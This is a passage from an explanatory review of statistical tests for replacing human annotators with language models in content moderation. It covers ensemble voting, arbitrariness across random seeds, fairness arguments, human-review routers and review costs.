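1. Leave out one annotator, A. For each post, find the share of the remaining annotators who gave the same label as A, and the share who gave the same label as the model.
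2. Count the posts on which the model's share is at least as high as A's, and the posts on which A's share is at least as high as the model's. Ties count for both.
3. Subtract a margin from A's result, because the model is cheaper. Calderon and colleagues suggest 0.1 for crowd workers, 0.15 for trained annotators and 0.2 for experts. Then use a paired t-test to check whether the model's result is significantly higher than A's reduced one.
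4. Repeat this for every annotator and correct for the number of tests. The Benjamini–Yekutieli correction sorts the *m* p-values and compares the *i*-th smallest with 0.05 × *i* / (*m* × (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/*m*)). With three annotators, the thresholds are 0.009, 0.018 and 0.027. All the p-values up to the largest one that meets its threshold count as significant.
5. Calculate the winning rate, which is the share of annotators over whom the model has a significant advantage. The model passes if this is at least 50%.

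In the example with 100 posts, the model does worse than A on the seven clear posts it got wrong, because B and C agreed with A. It does better on four of A's five dissents, where it gave the same label as B and C. The other posts are ties, so the model is at least as good as A on 93% of posts, and A is at least as good as the model on 96%. The crowd-worker margin reduces A's 96% to 86%, and the t-test gives a p-value of 0.019. The results for B and C are identical, so all three p-values are below 0.027 and the model passes with a winning rate of 100%.

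On a clear post, the left-out annotator agrees with everyone else, so the model can only tie or do worse. It can make up for errors on clear posts by matching the majority on disputed ones, and the margin allows some of the remaining errors. With the crowd-worker margin, the model in the example could pass with at most seven errors on clear posts. With the expert margin, it could pass with 15, contradicting unanimous experts on 18% of the clear posts.

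The margin is larger for experts because replacing them saves more money. That reasoning is weaker if a platform hired experts because mistakes have serious consequences. Calderon and colleagues accept any margin that researchers can justify, and they list how serious mistakes would be among the factors to consider.

When this test scores agreement on categories, the best possible model provably always gives the majority label. The test therefore can't show whether a model reproduces the spread of opinion.

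A program can also pass the test without ever detecting a rare label. Suppose the annotators unanimously call three of 100 posts toxic and the other 97 harmless. A program that never flags anything ties with the annotators on the 97 harmless posts, does worse on the three toxic ones, and passes with the crowd-worker margin. Calderon and colleagues suggest weighting each post by the inverse frequency of its majority label. The toxic posts then count as much in total as the harmless ones, and the program fails. But by their formula, the weighted sample carries only about as much information as 12 equally weighted posts, so researchers would need to add many more toxic posts.

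### AltRA-Test

The Alternative Annotator Test requires each annotator to label at least 30 or so posts that other annotators also labelled. Large crowdsourced datasets often don't meet this condition. For example, in a sample of 1,500 comments from the Measuring Hate Speech dataset, 7,912 annotators labelled about six comments each. *ALTRA-TEST* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) presents a test that doesn't use annotators' identities.

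The researchers draw posts at random, with replacement, and draw three human labels for each post. They calculate Krippendorff's alpha for these labels, *R*ₕ. Then they replace one of the three labels on each post with the model's label and calculate alpha again, *R*ₘ. They repeat this several hundred times, each time computing

adjusted gap = (*R*ₘ − *R*ₕ) + 0.1 × (1 − *R*ₕ)

The model passes if the fifth percentile of these gaps is above zero. The last term is the margin, which allows disagreement to rise by up to a tenth. For panels of *k* labels, the researchers multiply the margin by 3/*k*, because replacing one label matters less in a larger panel.

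This rule is simpler when the model uses each label as often as people do. The paper's formulas then imply that, given enough posts, the model passes if it disagrees with a random annotator less than 1.15 times as often as two annotators disagree with each other. In the example with 100 posts, two annotators disagree on 10% of posts, so the limit is 11.5%. The model disagrees with a random annotator on 13% (seven points from clear posts and six from disputed ones), so it would fail AltRA-Test despite passing the Alternative Annotator Test. Unlike a fixed margin of 0.1, AltRA-Test becomes stricter as annotators agree more.

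The statistical guarantee assumes that the posts are independent draws from the population of interest, that each has at least three human labels, and that the researchers fixed the model, prompt and margin in advance. As the number of posts grows, a model that falls short of the margin then has at most a 5% chance of passing, and one that meets it almost always passes.

Omar and colleagues checked the test on simulated data, where they knew the right answers. With 200 items and four possible labels, it passed 98% of the models that were more accurate than the simulated people and about 1% of those that were less accurate. With only two labels, it passed 82% of the more accurate models, so researchers testing yes-or-no moderation need more posts. On a set of photographs with known contents, it passed eight of the nine combinations of model and prompt that were at least as accurate as people,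 and none of the 36 that were less accurate.

The test is unreliable when human annotators hardly agree, because the margin is then very wide. A simulated model that gave random labels passed 62% to 92% of the time when human alpha was below 0.05, but never when it was above 0.1. Omar and colleagues recommend using the test only when alpha is at least 0.2.

AltRA-Test also doesn't work with the original labels if the sample contains only clear posts. Human alpha would be 1 and the margin zero, so even a model that matched every label would have an adjusted gap of zero and fail. Researchers would have to collect labels from new annotators, who will sometimes disagree.

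### Results on safety and hate speech data

None of the ten datasets that Calderon and colleagues used is about toxicity. The closest contains chatbot replies to queer teenagers, which experts rated for emotional support. GPT-4o passed the test overall, but for four of the ten questions the experts answered, no model passed.

Omar and colleagues tested 11 language models, ranging from small open models to Gemini 3.1 Pro, on three datasets close to moderation.

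| Dataset | What people rated | Human alpha | Passed the Alternative Annotator Test | Passed AltRA-Test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DICES-350 | Safety of chatbot conversations | 0.20 | 9 of 11 | 4 of 11 |
| ConvAbuse | Abuse directed at chatbots | 0.71 | 4 of 11 | 3 of 11 |
| Measuring Hate Speech | Severity of hate speech | 0.53 | not applicable | 0 of 11 |

All three datasets use scales with three or five steps, so the results don't directly show how well the models would make yes-or-no decisions.

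The count of nine passes on DICES-350 is probably too high. The comparison used a margin of 0.1, but Calderon and colleagues advise a smaller one when annotators agree poorly, as they did on this dataset. The comparison also used the best of up to five prompting methods for each model, which gave each model several chances to pass. Across all 20 datasets that Omar and colleagues studied, models passed AltRA-Test in 35% of cases with the default method and 47% with the best one.

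A model could also fail the test because the annotators made mistakes. Oesterling and colleagues found that some DICES annotators marked a conversation as unsafe because of what the user had written, although the instructions were to judge only the chatbot's reply. A model that followed the instructions would disagree with those annotators.

On the Measuring Hate Speech dataset, Gemini 3.1 Pro came closest to passing. Replacing one human label with the model's label lowered alpha from 0.53 to 0.51 on average. That drop is within the margin, but the result varied too much between samples for the model to pass.

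Omar and colleagues conclude that whether a model passes depends mainly on the dataset, so a company can't assume that a model that succeeds on one labelling task will do well on another.

### Whose opinions the model matches

A model passes both tests if it agrees with annotators more than they agree with each other. This standard works if the goal is to reproduce the majority label, but it can hide minority opinions. Omar and colleagues simulated two groups of annotators with different views. A model that followed the larger group usually passed, but a model that followed the smaller group rarely passed when the larger group dominated the panel, even if it represented the smaller group's views very accurately.

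This matters for hate speech because, as Calderon and colleagues note, the only annotator to recognise an offensive post is often from an underrepresented group. They suggest giving such annotators more weight.

Omar and colleagues propose testing each demographic group separately. Of the four models that passed AltRA-Test on DICES-350, only Gemma-3-12B, a small open model from Google, passed in all 13 groups. The other three failed among Latinx annotators. These failures were narrow, and with 13 tests per model, some could be due to chance.

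Another variant fails a model if it changes agreement by more than the margin in either direction. This test needs far more data. In simulations, a model exactly as accurate as the human annotators passed only 7% of the time with 100 items and 52% of the time with 300.

Even this variant measures only the total amount of disagreement. Suppose a model matches the majority on all 15 disputed posts in the earlier example but contradicts the annotators on five clear posts. It disagrees with a random annotator on 10% of posts, as often as two annotators disagree with each other, even though it departs from the majority only on posts that people agree about. Omar and colleagues leave it to future work to test whether a model's labels for each item have the same distribution as people's.

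### Models that pass can still disagree

Both tests evaluate one model at a time. If researchers run the Alternative Annotator Test on 100 posts that three crowd workers labeled unanimously, a model passes only if it gets five or fewer wrong.

Two models that each match the consensus label on 95% of clear posts would therefore both pass. They could disagree with each other on between 0% and 10% of those posts, depending on how their errors overlap. With ten such models, at least two could disagree on up to half the posts.

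| How the models' errors overlap | Posts on which two models disagree | Posts on which at least two of ten models disagree |
|---|---|---|
| All the same | 0% | 0% |
| Independent | 9.5% | 40% |
| No overlap | 10% | 50% |

Each model makes five errors in every row, so the test gives the same result each time. Models that differ only in their random seed would probably be closer to the top row. The reseeded ToxiGen classifiers shared about 77% of their errors. Two models with 95% accuracy and that much overlap would disagree on 2.3% of posts.

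In the bottom row, nine of the ten models give each of the 50 contested posts the consensus label, and one gives it the opposite label. Each model misclassifies five of the 100 posts, and no two models misclassify the same post. How a contested post is labelled therefore depends on which of the passing models the platform chooses.

Researchers already have the labels from every model they tested, so along with the list of models that passed, they could easily report how often those models disagree with each other on clear posts.

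### Do errors on clear posts disqualify a model?

Gomez and colleagues argue that moderation models can add arbitrariness of their own, because they disagree about posts on which annotators are unanimous. We could go further and conclude that such models shouldn't stand in for people at all, since a model that labels a post toxic when every annotator labeled it harmless has given a label that none of the people it is replacing gave.

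One reply is that human annotators are inconsistent too. *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026) cites research that found low agreement among annotators labeling German hate speech, even when they had detailed guidelines.

We shouldn't count every disagreement with a human label as the model's mistake, because sometimes the model is right. An example from outside moderation is *When Hate Meets Facts* (2026), which reports 754 cases where a person and a language model disagreed about whether a claim made in hate speech was worth fact-checking. An adjudicator agreed with the person in 78% of them and with the model in 18%.

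New annotators also disagree with some consensus labels on clear posts, so we shouldn't expect a model to match every one. But the model should disagree with these labels no more often than new annotators do.

Another reply is that language models may vary less than people. *Improving Labeling Consistency with Detailed Constitutional Definitions and AI-Driven Evaluation* (2026) compared three people with three leading models, all using the same written definitions to label 392 chatbot conversations. The equal panel sizes make this comparison fairer than most.

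| Category | Split among three people, per 1,000 conversations | Split among three models, per 1,000 conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Hate speech | 23.0 | 13.5 |
| Harassment | 43.4 | 37.9 |

The differences are too small to tell us much. For hate speech, the people split on nine conversations and the models on about five.

*Rating the Raters* provides stronger evidence. Nine language models rating hate speech agreed with one another more than people did, with an alpha of 0.86 compared with 0.66. But agreement between each model and the median human rating averaged only 0.70 on weighted Cohen's kappa. The two coefficients aren't directly comparable, but the gap suggests that the models depart from human judgement in some of the same ways. Consistency is useful when a company wants to apply one rule to every post, but it doesn't show that the models apply the rule correctly.

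The best argument for substituting models for human annotators is that an overall estimate can be accurate even if many individual labels are wrong. A platform that wants to know what share of its posts are toxic doesn't need to classify each one correctly, because missed toxic posts and wrongly flagged harmless ones partly cancel out. *Rating the Raters* found a correlation of 0.92 between comment scores based only on human ratings and scores based only on models' ratings. But a high correlation doesn't rule out a consistent bias, because models could rank comments in the same order as people do but rate them all as more hateful.

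A model's labelling errors may not cancel out. *Hatebench in the era of safer LLMs* (2026) accepted some errors from GPT-5-mini in order to label far more text than people could. On texts that already had human labels, the model called 748 non-hateful texts hateful but only 270 hateful texts non-hateful. Its count of hateful texts was therefore 478 higher than the human count, though some of the human labels may have been wrong.

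A small sample of human labels can correct this kind of bias. Suppose 3% of a platform's posts are toxic, and a model misses 10% of those and wrongly flags 1% of the harmless posts. The model classifies 98.7% of posts correctly, but it flags 3.67% of all posts, which overstates the toxic share by more than a fifth. If people label a random 5,000 posts, the average difference between the model's labels and theirs gives an estimate of how much to subtract from the 3.67%. The corrected estimate would be about 3%, give or take 0.31 percentage points, compared with 0.47 points using the 5,000 human labels alone. Calderon and colleagues cite several methods for making such corrections.

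Each correction applies only to the population that the human-rated sample came from. *Rating the Raters* found that differences between models' ratings depended on which group a comment targeted. A researcher comparing hate speech against different groups would therefore need a human-rated sample of comments for each group.

A model can stand in for human annotators when making overall estimates, as long as people label a random sample to correct the model's bias. It can usually label training data too, if it errs no more often than new annotators and its errors are scattered, because a classifier can average out scattered errors. But if the model mislabels every post in which someone quotes abuse to condemn it, the classifier will learn the same mistake.

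The critics are right when the goal is to reproduce the spread of opinion among annotators. A model misrepresents that spread if it disagrees with annotators on clear posts and gives only the majority's view on disputed ones. Making the model more consistent worsens the second problem, because its answers then show even less of the annotators' disagreement.

Passing a test for replacing human annotators shows that a model agrees with people well enough on average, but it doesn't justify using the model's label as the final decision on a post. Removing someone's harmless joke isn't offset by missing a threat elsewhere. If another model that also passed would have kept the joke up, the test result can't justify removing it.

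## Whether arbitrary decisions are unfair, and what voting and human review can repair

Suppose a platform removes a harmless joke that it would have kept if it had trained its model with a different random seed. The user can complain that the joke broke no rule. Some critics think the user can also complain that the decision depended on chance, and that this second complaint would hold even if the post had deserved removal. The two complaints need different remedies. A vote among several models makes decisions depend less on chance, but the result will still be wrong if most of the models classify the joke wrongly.

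### The judge who flips a coin

Gomez and colleagues argue that deciding by chance is itself a wrong. They compare a content removal that depends on a model's random seed to a judge settling a case by flipping a coin, and they assess the judge's conduct against the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a treaty that binds 173 countries.

Article 19 of the treaty protects freedom of expression and allows restrictions only if the law provides for them and they are necessary for an aim such as public order or the rights of others. Article 14 guarantees a fair hearing before an impartial tribunal. Gomez and colleagues read the two together as requiring anyone who restricts speech to follow a rule, apply it impartially and be open to challenge. The judge with the coin follows no rule and keeps the coin hidden. A user couldn't discover this arbitrariness even with full access to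 the platform's model, because it shows up only when someone compares that model with others. Articles 2 and 26 forbid discrimination, and the argument under them relies on the finding that the models conflicted more often about some groups than others.

The researchers write that the fault lies in the randomness, so it remains even when the verdict is legally correct. They also say that the same 34% conflict rate would not have violated free expression or fair procedure if the models had differed for clear and explainable reasons.

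The researchers acknowledge that the treaty binds states and not companies, but argue that it reaches platforms indirectly through laws such as the European Union's Digital Services Act and the United Kingdom's Online Safety Act. The argument therefore works better as a standard for judging platforms than as a legal claim against one.

The comparison with a judge who flips a coin in every case is also inexact. That judge may give different verdicts to two people who said the same thing, whereas a fine-tuned classifier always gives the same text the same label, because the platform draws the random seed once, before the model classifies anything. Prompted language models are closer to the judge, since their answers can change from one run to the next. A better comparison for the classifier might be a court that picks one of several equally good rulebooks at random and applies it to everybody.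 That seems less unfair than a coin toss in each case, although nobody can read the rules the classifier applies.

The claim about correct verdicts is the hardest to accept, at least for clear posts. If every annotator calls a post a threat and the policy forbids threats, the platform can justify the removal by pointing to the post and the policy. A model trained with another seed might have missed the threat, but users aren't normally entitled to benefit from a mistake. Criminal courts insist on fair procedure even for guilty defendants, partly because there is often no other way to establish who is guilty, whereas anyone can check a removal by rereading the post. When annotators split evenly, the platform has no such justification, and the complaint that chance decided the matter is much stronger.

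### One rule applied everywhere

Two years earlier, Creel and Hellman (2022) had argued nearly the opposite in *The Algorithmic Leviathan*, that an isolated arbitrary decision wrongs nobody unless some other right is at stake. Their article is about hiring and lending, and Gomez and colleagues describe it as the closest work to their own.

They reach this view by asking what "arbitrary" could mean. If it means unconstrained by rules, algorithms aren't arbitrary, because they apply the same rule to every input. If it means unpredictable, a rejected applicant may have a complaint, but only if the employer announced its criteria and the applicant relied on them, which makes the wrong closer to a broken promise.

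Creel and Hellman think the most plausible meaning of "arbitrary" is that a decision doesn't serve the decision-maker's own aims, as when a lender uses a poor test and turns away people who would have repaid. An applicant could complain about this only if they had a right to have the lender pursue its own profit efficiently, and Creel and Hellman see no reason to think that anyone has such a right.

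They worry about scale. An applicant rejected because of a quirk in one employer's software can apply elsewhere, unless every employer uses the same software. Buying from different companies may not help, because models trained on the same data tend to make the same mistakes. The harm depends on how complete the exclusion is and how much the opportunity matters. Exclusion on that scale needs a justification, and there is none if the rule is arbitrary.

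Moderation fits the exceptions in this argument better than hiring does. Platforms publish rules and users rely on them, so a platform that removes a permitted joke breaks something like a promise. Creel and Hellman also make an exception for areas such as criminal justice, where other rights require non-arbitrary decisions, and Gomez and colleagues could say that free expression is one of those rights. But the broken promise explains only what is wrong with mistaken removals, because a platform that removes a real threat has followed its rules, whichever random seed its model used.

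The worry about scale also applies to moderation. Many publishers took their toxicity scores from Perspective API, so a commenter whose dialect it wrongly scored as toxic would have met the same obstacle on all of their sites. Separate training runs would have helped that commenter little. The reseeded ToxiGen classifiers shared about 77% of their errors, so if one misclassified a post, another would have classified it correctly only about a quarter of the time.

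### Human moderators vary too

Without a model, a platform would need human moderators, who regularly overrule each other. In *The Gray Area*, Alipour, Phadke and colleagues (2026) analysed 4.3 million decisions to approve or remove content, taken from five years of logs from 24 Reddit communities. They call a case disputed if at least two moderators, human or automated, made conflicting decisions about it.

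Disputed cases account for 13.5% of the decisions. The paper describes this as one case in seven, but every disputed case involves at least two decisions, so the share of cases is lower. Moderators disputed at most about 8% of the roughly 3.7 million comments in the logs. They might also have disagreed about the rest, because at least four in five comments have only one recorded decision. The communities aren't typical of Reddit either, because they had chosen to publish their logs and most are political or controversial.

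Many disputes began with a bot, though the paper's figures are hard to reconcile. Bots took part in 46% of disputed activity by one count, but by another, 87% of disputes began with a bot's decision and ended with a human's. Simple keyword filters caused many of these disputes. One filter, meant to catch transgender topics, removed a comment containing "entrenched" because it matched "tren". These were often mistakes on posts that were easy to judge, and people corrected them.

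Human moderators also reversed each other's decisions. The moderator who reversed a decision had been moderating for only 51 days longer, on average, than the one who made it. Trolling made up almost 10% of disputed cases but only 5% of undisputed ones, perhaps because moderators have to guess what the writer intended.

Language models didn't resolve these disputes the way the moderators finally did. Alipour and colleagues gave six models each community's rules and a comment, then asked whether to approve or remove it. The best model, Llama 70B, had a macro-F1 of about 0.51 on disputes between humans, roughly what guessing would achieve. It scored 0.59 on cases where people had overruled a bot and 0.61 on undisputed human decisions. Even 0.61 is low, so the model often failed to predict moderators' decisions even when nobody had disputed them.

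A user who is judged by people therefore also depends on chance, because the decision can vary with who is on duty. In the experiment by Abercrombie and colleagues, people repeated their own answers about hard examples of offensive language just 74% of the time. Gomez and colleagues could answer that human moderators differ because they interpret the rules differently, and that they can explain their interpretations, but this would be only partly true.

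A large group of moderators has one advantage over a single model, which is that its members have different quirks. A user whom one moderator misjudges may get a better decision from another. If a platform replaces them all with one model, it applies the same quirks to every user.

### Majority votes and selective ensembles

A developer can make verdicts depend less on the seed by training several models and taking a majority vote. If 14% of the models a developer might train would flag a harmless joke, a single model has a 14% chance of flagging it, but a majority of five has only a 2% chance. Voting helps much less when the models are closely divided. If 45% would flag the joke, a majority of five still has a 41% chance of flagging it.

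Black, Leino and Fredrikson (2021), in *Selective Ensembles for Consistent Predictions*, handle close votes by letting the group abstain. Their method has four steps.

1. Train a number of models, each with its own random seed.
2. Let every model classify the item, and count the votes for the two most popular labels.
3. Calculate how likely a split at least this uneven would be if each of those votes were a fair coin toss.
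4. If that probability is no higher than a chosen limit *α*, return the more popular label. Otherwise, abstain.

With yes-or-no verdicts and an *α* of 0.05, the test requires the following majorities.

| Models in the ensemble | Matching votes needed for a verdict |
|---|---|
| 5 | never enough |
| 10 | 9 |
| 15 | 12 |
| 20 | 15 |
| 35 | 24 |

An ensemble of five models always abstains, even when the vote is unanimous, because five coin tosses all land the same way 6.25% of the time, too often for the test to rule out chance. With 35 models, a vote of 30 to five, which is about the average split in the ToxiGen conflicts, passes the test easily. The ensemble would treat that post as settled, even though the arbitrariness measure counts it as a conflict.

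Black and colleagues prove that, on any item, the ensemble has at most an *α* chance of returning a label other than the one most such models would give. If ensembles abstain on a share *β* of items, two of them will therefore give different outputs on at most 2(*α* + *β*) of items on average. With *α* = 0.05 and *β* = 0.024, that limit is about 15%.

The measured results were much better than the limit. Black and colleagues trained hundreds of models on each of seven datasets of tables and images, none of them about moderation. No two selective ensembles gave conflicting labels to the same test item, though this count apparently leaves out items on which one ensemble answered and another abstained. The table gives three of the results for models that differed only in their seed. The last two columns are calculated from the published accuracy and abstention rates.

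| Dataset | Items with a conflict among single models | Abstentions by ensembles of 20 | Errors by ordinary majority vote | Errors left after abstaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German Credit (loan risk) | 57.0% | 16.5% | 25.3% | 17.1% |
| Adult (income) | 8.7% | 2.4% | 15.8% | 14.6% |
| Fashion-MNIST (pictures of clothes) | 6.1% | 3.6% | 8.0% | 6.2% |

When the ensembles abstained, they gave up very little, because an ordinary vote would have been right on only about half of those items. But most of the errors remained, and on the income data the ensembles still gave a wrong answer for 14.6% of people. The models largely share these errors, so a vote among them can't reveal the mistakes.

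Lockfisch and colleagues therefore see some value in disagreement, since a split among the models can prompt a doctor to look at the scan. When the researchers switched to a larger network, the models began to disagree on some images that every version of the smaller network had gotten wrong, so comparing models could now detect those errors. The number of scans to check would vary widely, since at least two models conflicted on 1.2% of images in one experiment and 50% in another.

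Voting also makes a shared error harder to escape. Suppose 90% of the possible models would remove a particular harmless joke. The joke has a 10% chance of staying up if one model chosen at random decides, but less than a 1% chance if five such models decide by majority vote.

### Choosing a model at random

Voting removes chance from decisions, whereas Creel and Hellman recommend adding it by having employers keep several equally good classifiers and pick one at random for each decision. In their example, 1,000 people apply for a job and ten of them are well qualified. One classifier finds nine of the ten but misses Juan, while another misses Alice. An employer that always uses the same classifier shuts out the same person every time. Choosing between the two at random gives both applicants a chance without losing accuracy.

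A moderation system that picked a model at random for each post would treat users arbitrarily. The same joke could stay up on Monday and come down on Tuesday, and a person posting abuse could resubmit it until a lenient model let it through. Random choice suits hiring better, because an applicant needs only one employer to say yes. Platforms could instead each use a different model, which would keep decisions consistent within each platform while letting users whose posts are removed try another.

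Neither arrangement corrects an error that all the models share. If every classifier rejects Juan, it makes no difference which one the employer picks.

### Sending posts to human reviewers

When an ensemble abstains, somebody still has to decide about the post. Researchers have built systems called routers that choose which posts go to human moderators, and some are designed to predict where people would disagree.

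Villate-Castillo, Del Ser and Sanz (2024), in *A Collaborative Content Moderation Framework for Toxicity Detection*, trained a small language model to do two jobs at once. It classified each comment as toxic or not, and it predicted how much the annotators had disagreed, on this scale:

disagreement = 1 − 2 × |share of annotators who said "toxic" − 0.5|

The result is 0 for a unanimous comment and 1 for an even split.

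A comment could go to a moderator for two reasons. The first was that the model's verdict was uncertain, which the researchers tested with conformal prediction. This method turns a model's probabilities into a set of labels that contains the correct one at a chosen rate, in this case 90%. The developer runs the model on new labelled comments and checks the probability it gave to each correct label. If that probability was at least 0.3 for about 90% of the comments, the set for any later comment includes every label with a probability of 0.3 or more. A comment with probabilities of 0.65 for "toxic" and 0.35 for "not toxic" therefore keeps both labels, and a moderator reviews it. When "toxic" has a probability of 0.97, it is the only label left in the set, and the model's label is used.

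The other reason for review was predicted disagreement. A similar calibration puts a range around each prediction, and the comment goes to review if the top of that range is above a limit the moderators choose.

A moderator reviewing the comments that kept both labels would have found that the model had misclassified 35% to 42% of them, depending on the version. The 90% guarantee is an average over all comments, and it holds only if new comments resemble those used for calibration. Whether a comment kept both labels was only weakly correlated with how much people had disagreed about it (0.24 to 0.28), so a router that uses only one of these signals will miss many of the comments the other would flag.

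Wawer and Chudziak (2026), in *Knowing When to Escalate*, built a router that uses both the verdicts of prompted language models and the reasons they give. They tested it on 1,000 comments from the Measuring Hate Speech dataset. They gave GPT-5.4-Nano, a small OpenAI model, five prompts that each emphasised a different concern: harm, context, community norms, free expression or the law. Each of the five resulting agents decided whether to keep or remove each comment and wrote a justification. Software then measured how similar the justifications were in meaning.

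The router sorts comments by whether at least four of the five agents agreed and whether their justifications were similar.

| Agents' verdicts | Agents' justifications | Comments | Average human disagreement (0 to 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agree | Different | 197 | 0.34 |
| Agree | Similar | 41 | 0.59 |
| Disagree | Different | 635 | 0.73 |
| Disagree | Similar | 127 | 0.81 |

Wawer and Chudziak suggest that the comments in the last row may involve a conflict of values, because the agents identified the same things but weighed them differently. They acknowledge that missing context could produce the same pattern, and that a model may invent its justification after choosing a verdict.

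The router's signal correlated with human disagreement at *r* = 0.41, which accounts for about 17% of the variation. It identified the quarter of comments that people disagreed about most with a ROC AUC of 0.72, where guessing scores 0.5. Vote entropy, which measures only how evenly the agents' verdicts split, reached 0.66, so the justifications add some information. A classifier trained on 200 comments with known human disagreement reached 0.73, only slightly better than the router, which was not trained on human disagreement.

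This would be hard to turn into a practical review queue. The agents disagreed about 762 of the 1,000 comments. If moderators reviewed all of those, the platform would save little work, and at most a third of the queue could come from the most disputed quarter of comments. If they reviewed only the 127 where the agents gave similar justifications, they would see at most about half of that quarter. Wawer and Chudziak consider agreement for similar reasons a good basis for automation, but people disagreed more about those comments than about the ones where the agents agreed for different reasons. This may be chance, since the second row, where the agents agreed for similar reasons, has only 41 comments.

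### Why clear posts get past these routers

A router that predicts human disagreement is poorly suited to catching clear posts that divide the models, because people agree about those posts. In Wawer and Chudziak's test, sending a moderator a comment that all its annotators rated the same way counts as a false alarm, even if the model would have misclassified it. A router that does better on this test will therefore send moderators fewer of these posts.

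Suppose people disagree about 100 of 1,000 posts, and models retrained with different random seeds disagree about 40 of the other 900. A system that perfectly predicted human disagreement would send moderators the 100 posts that people dispute, but none of the 40 that only the models dispute.

The conformal test might catch some of those 40, since it is based on the model's uncertainty. But it uses only one model, which can be confident about a post that another version would confidently label the other way. Black and colleagues cite earlier work showing that a model's confidence may not indicate whether versions with other seeds would agree.

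Chance disagreement among models also seems to predict human disagreement poorly. When Wawer and Chudziak gave all five agents the same prompt, leaving random sampling as the only difference between them, the router lost its advantage over a simpler measure of how much the justifications differed.

Yet a human reviewer helps most on clear posts. If 2% of people would dissent on a post, a single reviewer gives the majority's verdict 98% of the time, and so usually corrects the model's mistake. If people are split 60 to 40, a single reviewer gives the majority's verdict only 60% of the time, so the review mostly replaces chance in the model's decision with chance in who reviews the post.

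A platform can find clear posts on which its models disagree by running at least two versions with different seeds and having someone review the posts they classify differently, regardless of how much human disagreement it predicts. To find posts that every version misjudges, it needs appeals and random checks of the verdicts on which the models agree. It can't count on moderators to notice these mistakes unprompted. In the political communities that Alipour and colleagues studied, a filter removed comments containing the word "idiot", including one whose writer was describing their own behaviour, and moderators rarely disputed these removals.

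### What review costs

How much content people can review depends on how many moderators a platform employs. In *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation*, Tonneau, Thurgood and colleagues (2026) estimated how many moderators Twitter, now X, would need. They had native speakers of eight languages label 540,000 tweets from a single day in September 2022. About 0.29% were hateful, which implies roughly 225,000 hateful tweets a day in those languages.

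Five months later, 80% of the hateful tweets were still online. Tweets that annotators had labelled hateful with more confidence were no more likely to have disappeared, although the test could have missed a modest difference. Twitter does not seem to have dealt with the clear cases first.

Tonneau and colleagues then simulated a review system. A classifier scores every tweet, and moderators work down a list ranked by both the score and the attention each tweet got in its first ten minutes. Half of the hateful tweets fell in the top 3.2% of scores. In a language with ten million tweets a day, moderators would have to read 320,000 a day to find that half.

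With the number of moderators X reported in 2023, the system would have prevented 24.5% of exposure to hateful tweets, on average across the six languages with staffing figures. Preventing 80% of exposure would cost much more.

| Content | Annual cost of preventing 80% of exposure |
|---|---|
| German | about $21 million |
| English | about 1.3% of Twitter's revenue |
| All eight languages | about 7.9% of Twitter's revenue |

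Twitter's revenue was $5.08 billion in 2021, so the English figure comes to about $66 million. The researchers assumed a wage of $20 an hour, adjusted for local prices, and a more laborious review process than platforms probably use, so the real costs may be lower.

This money would pay for finding hate speech but would do little for a user whose harmless joke was removed. Human review removes chance from some verdicts, but the list depends on one classifier's scores, so a different random seed would still change which tweets moderators see first.

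We can roughly estimate the cost of reviewing conflicts between models. Majumdar and colleagues collected 1.14 billion Bluesky posts over about ten months, or about 3.7 million a day. The average pair of reseeded Jigsaw classifiers conflicted on 1.3% of Wikipedia comments, and at least two of the 20 conflicted on 4.7%. We assume that such models would conflict equally often on Bluesky posts, and that a reviewer earning $20 an hour would need 30 seconds for each post.

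| What people review | Posts a day | Hours a day | Cost a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every conflict between two models | 48,000 | 400 | $2.9 million |
| Every conflict among 20 models | 174,000 | 1,450 | $10.6 million |

A selective ensemble of 20 would send fewer posts than the second row, because it abstains only when fewer than 15 models agree.

If the budget doesn't cover human review of every post that divides the models, the platform could use predictions of human disagreement to decide which posts to review first. It could start with those that people are least likely to dispute, because one reviewer is usually enough to settle them. A disputed post may need three reviewers, and if they keep splitting over the same kind of post, the policy team has to decide what the rule should be.
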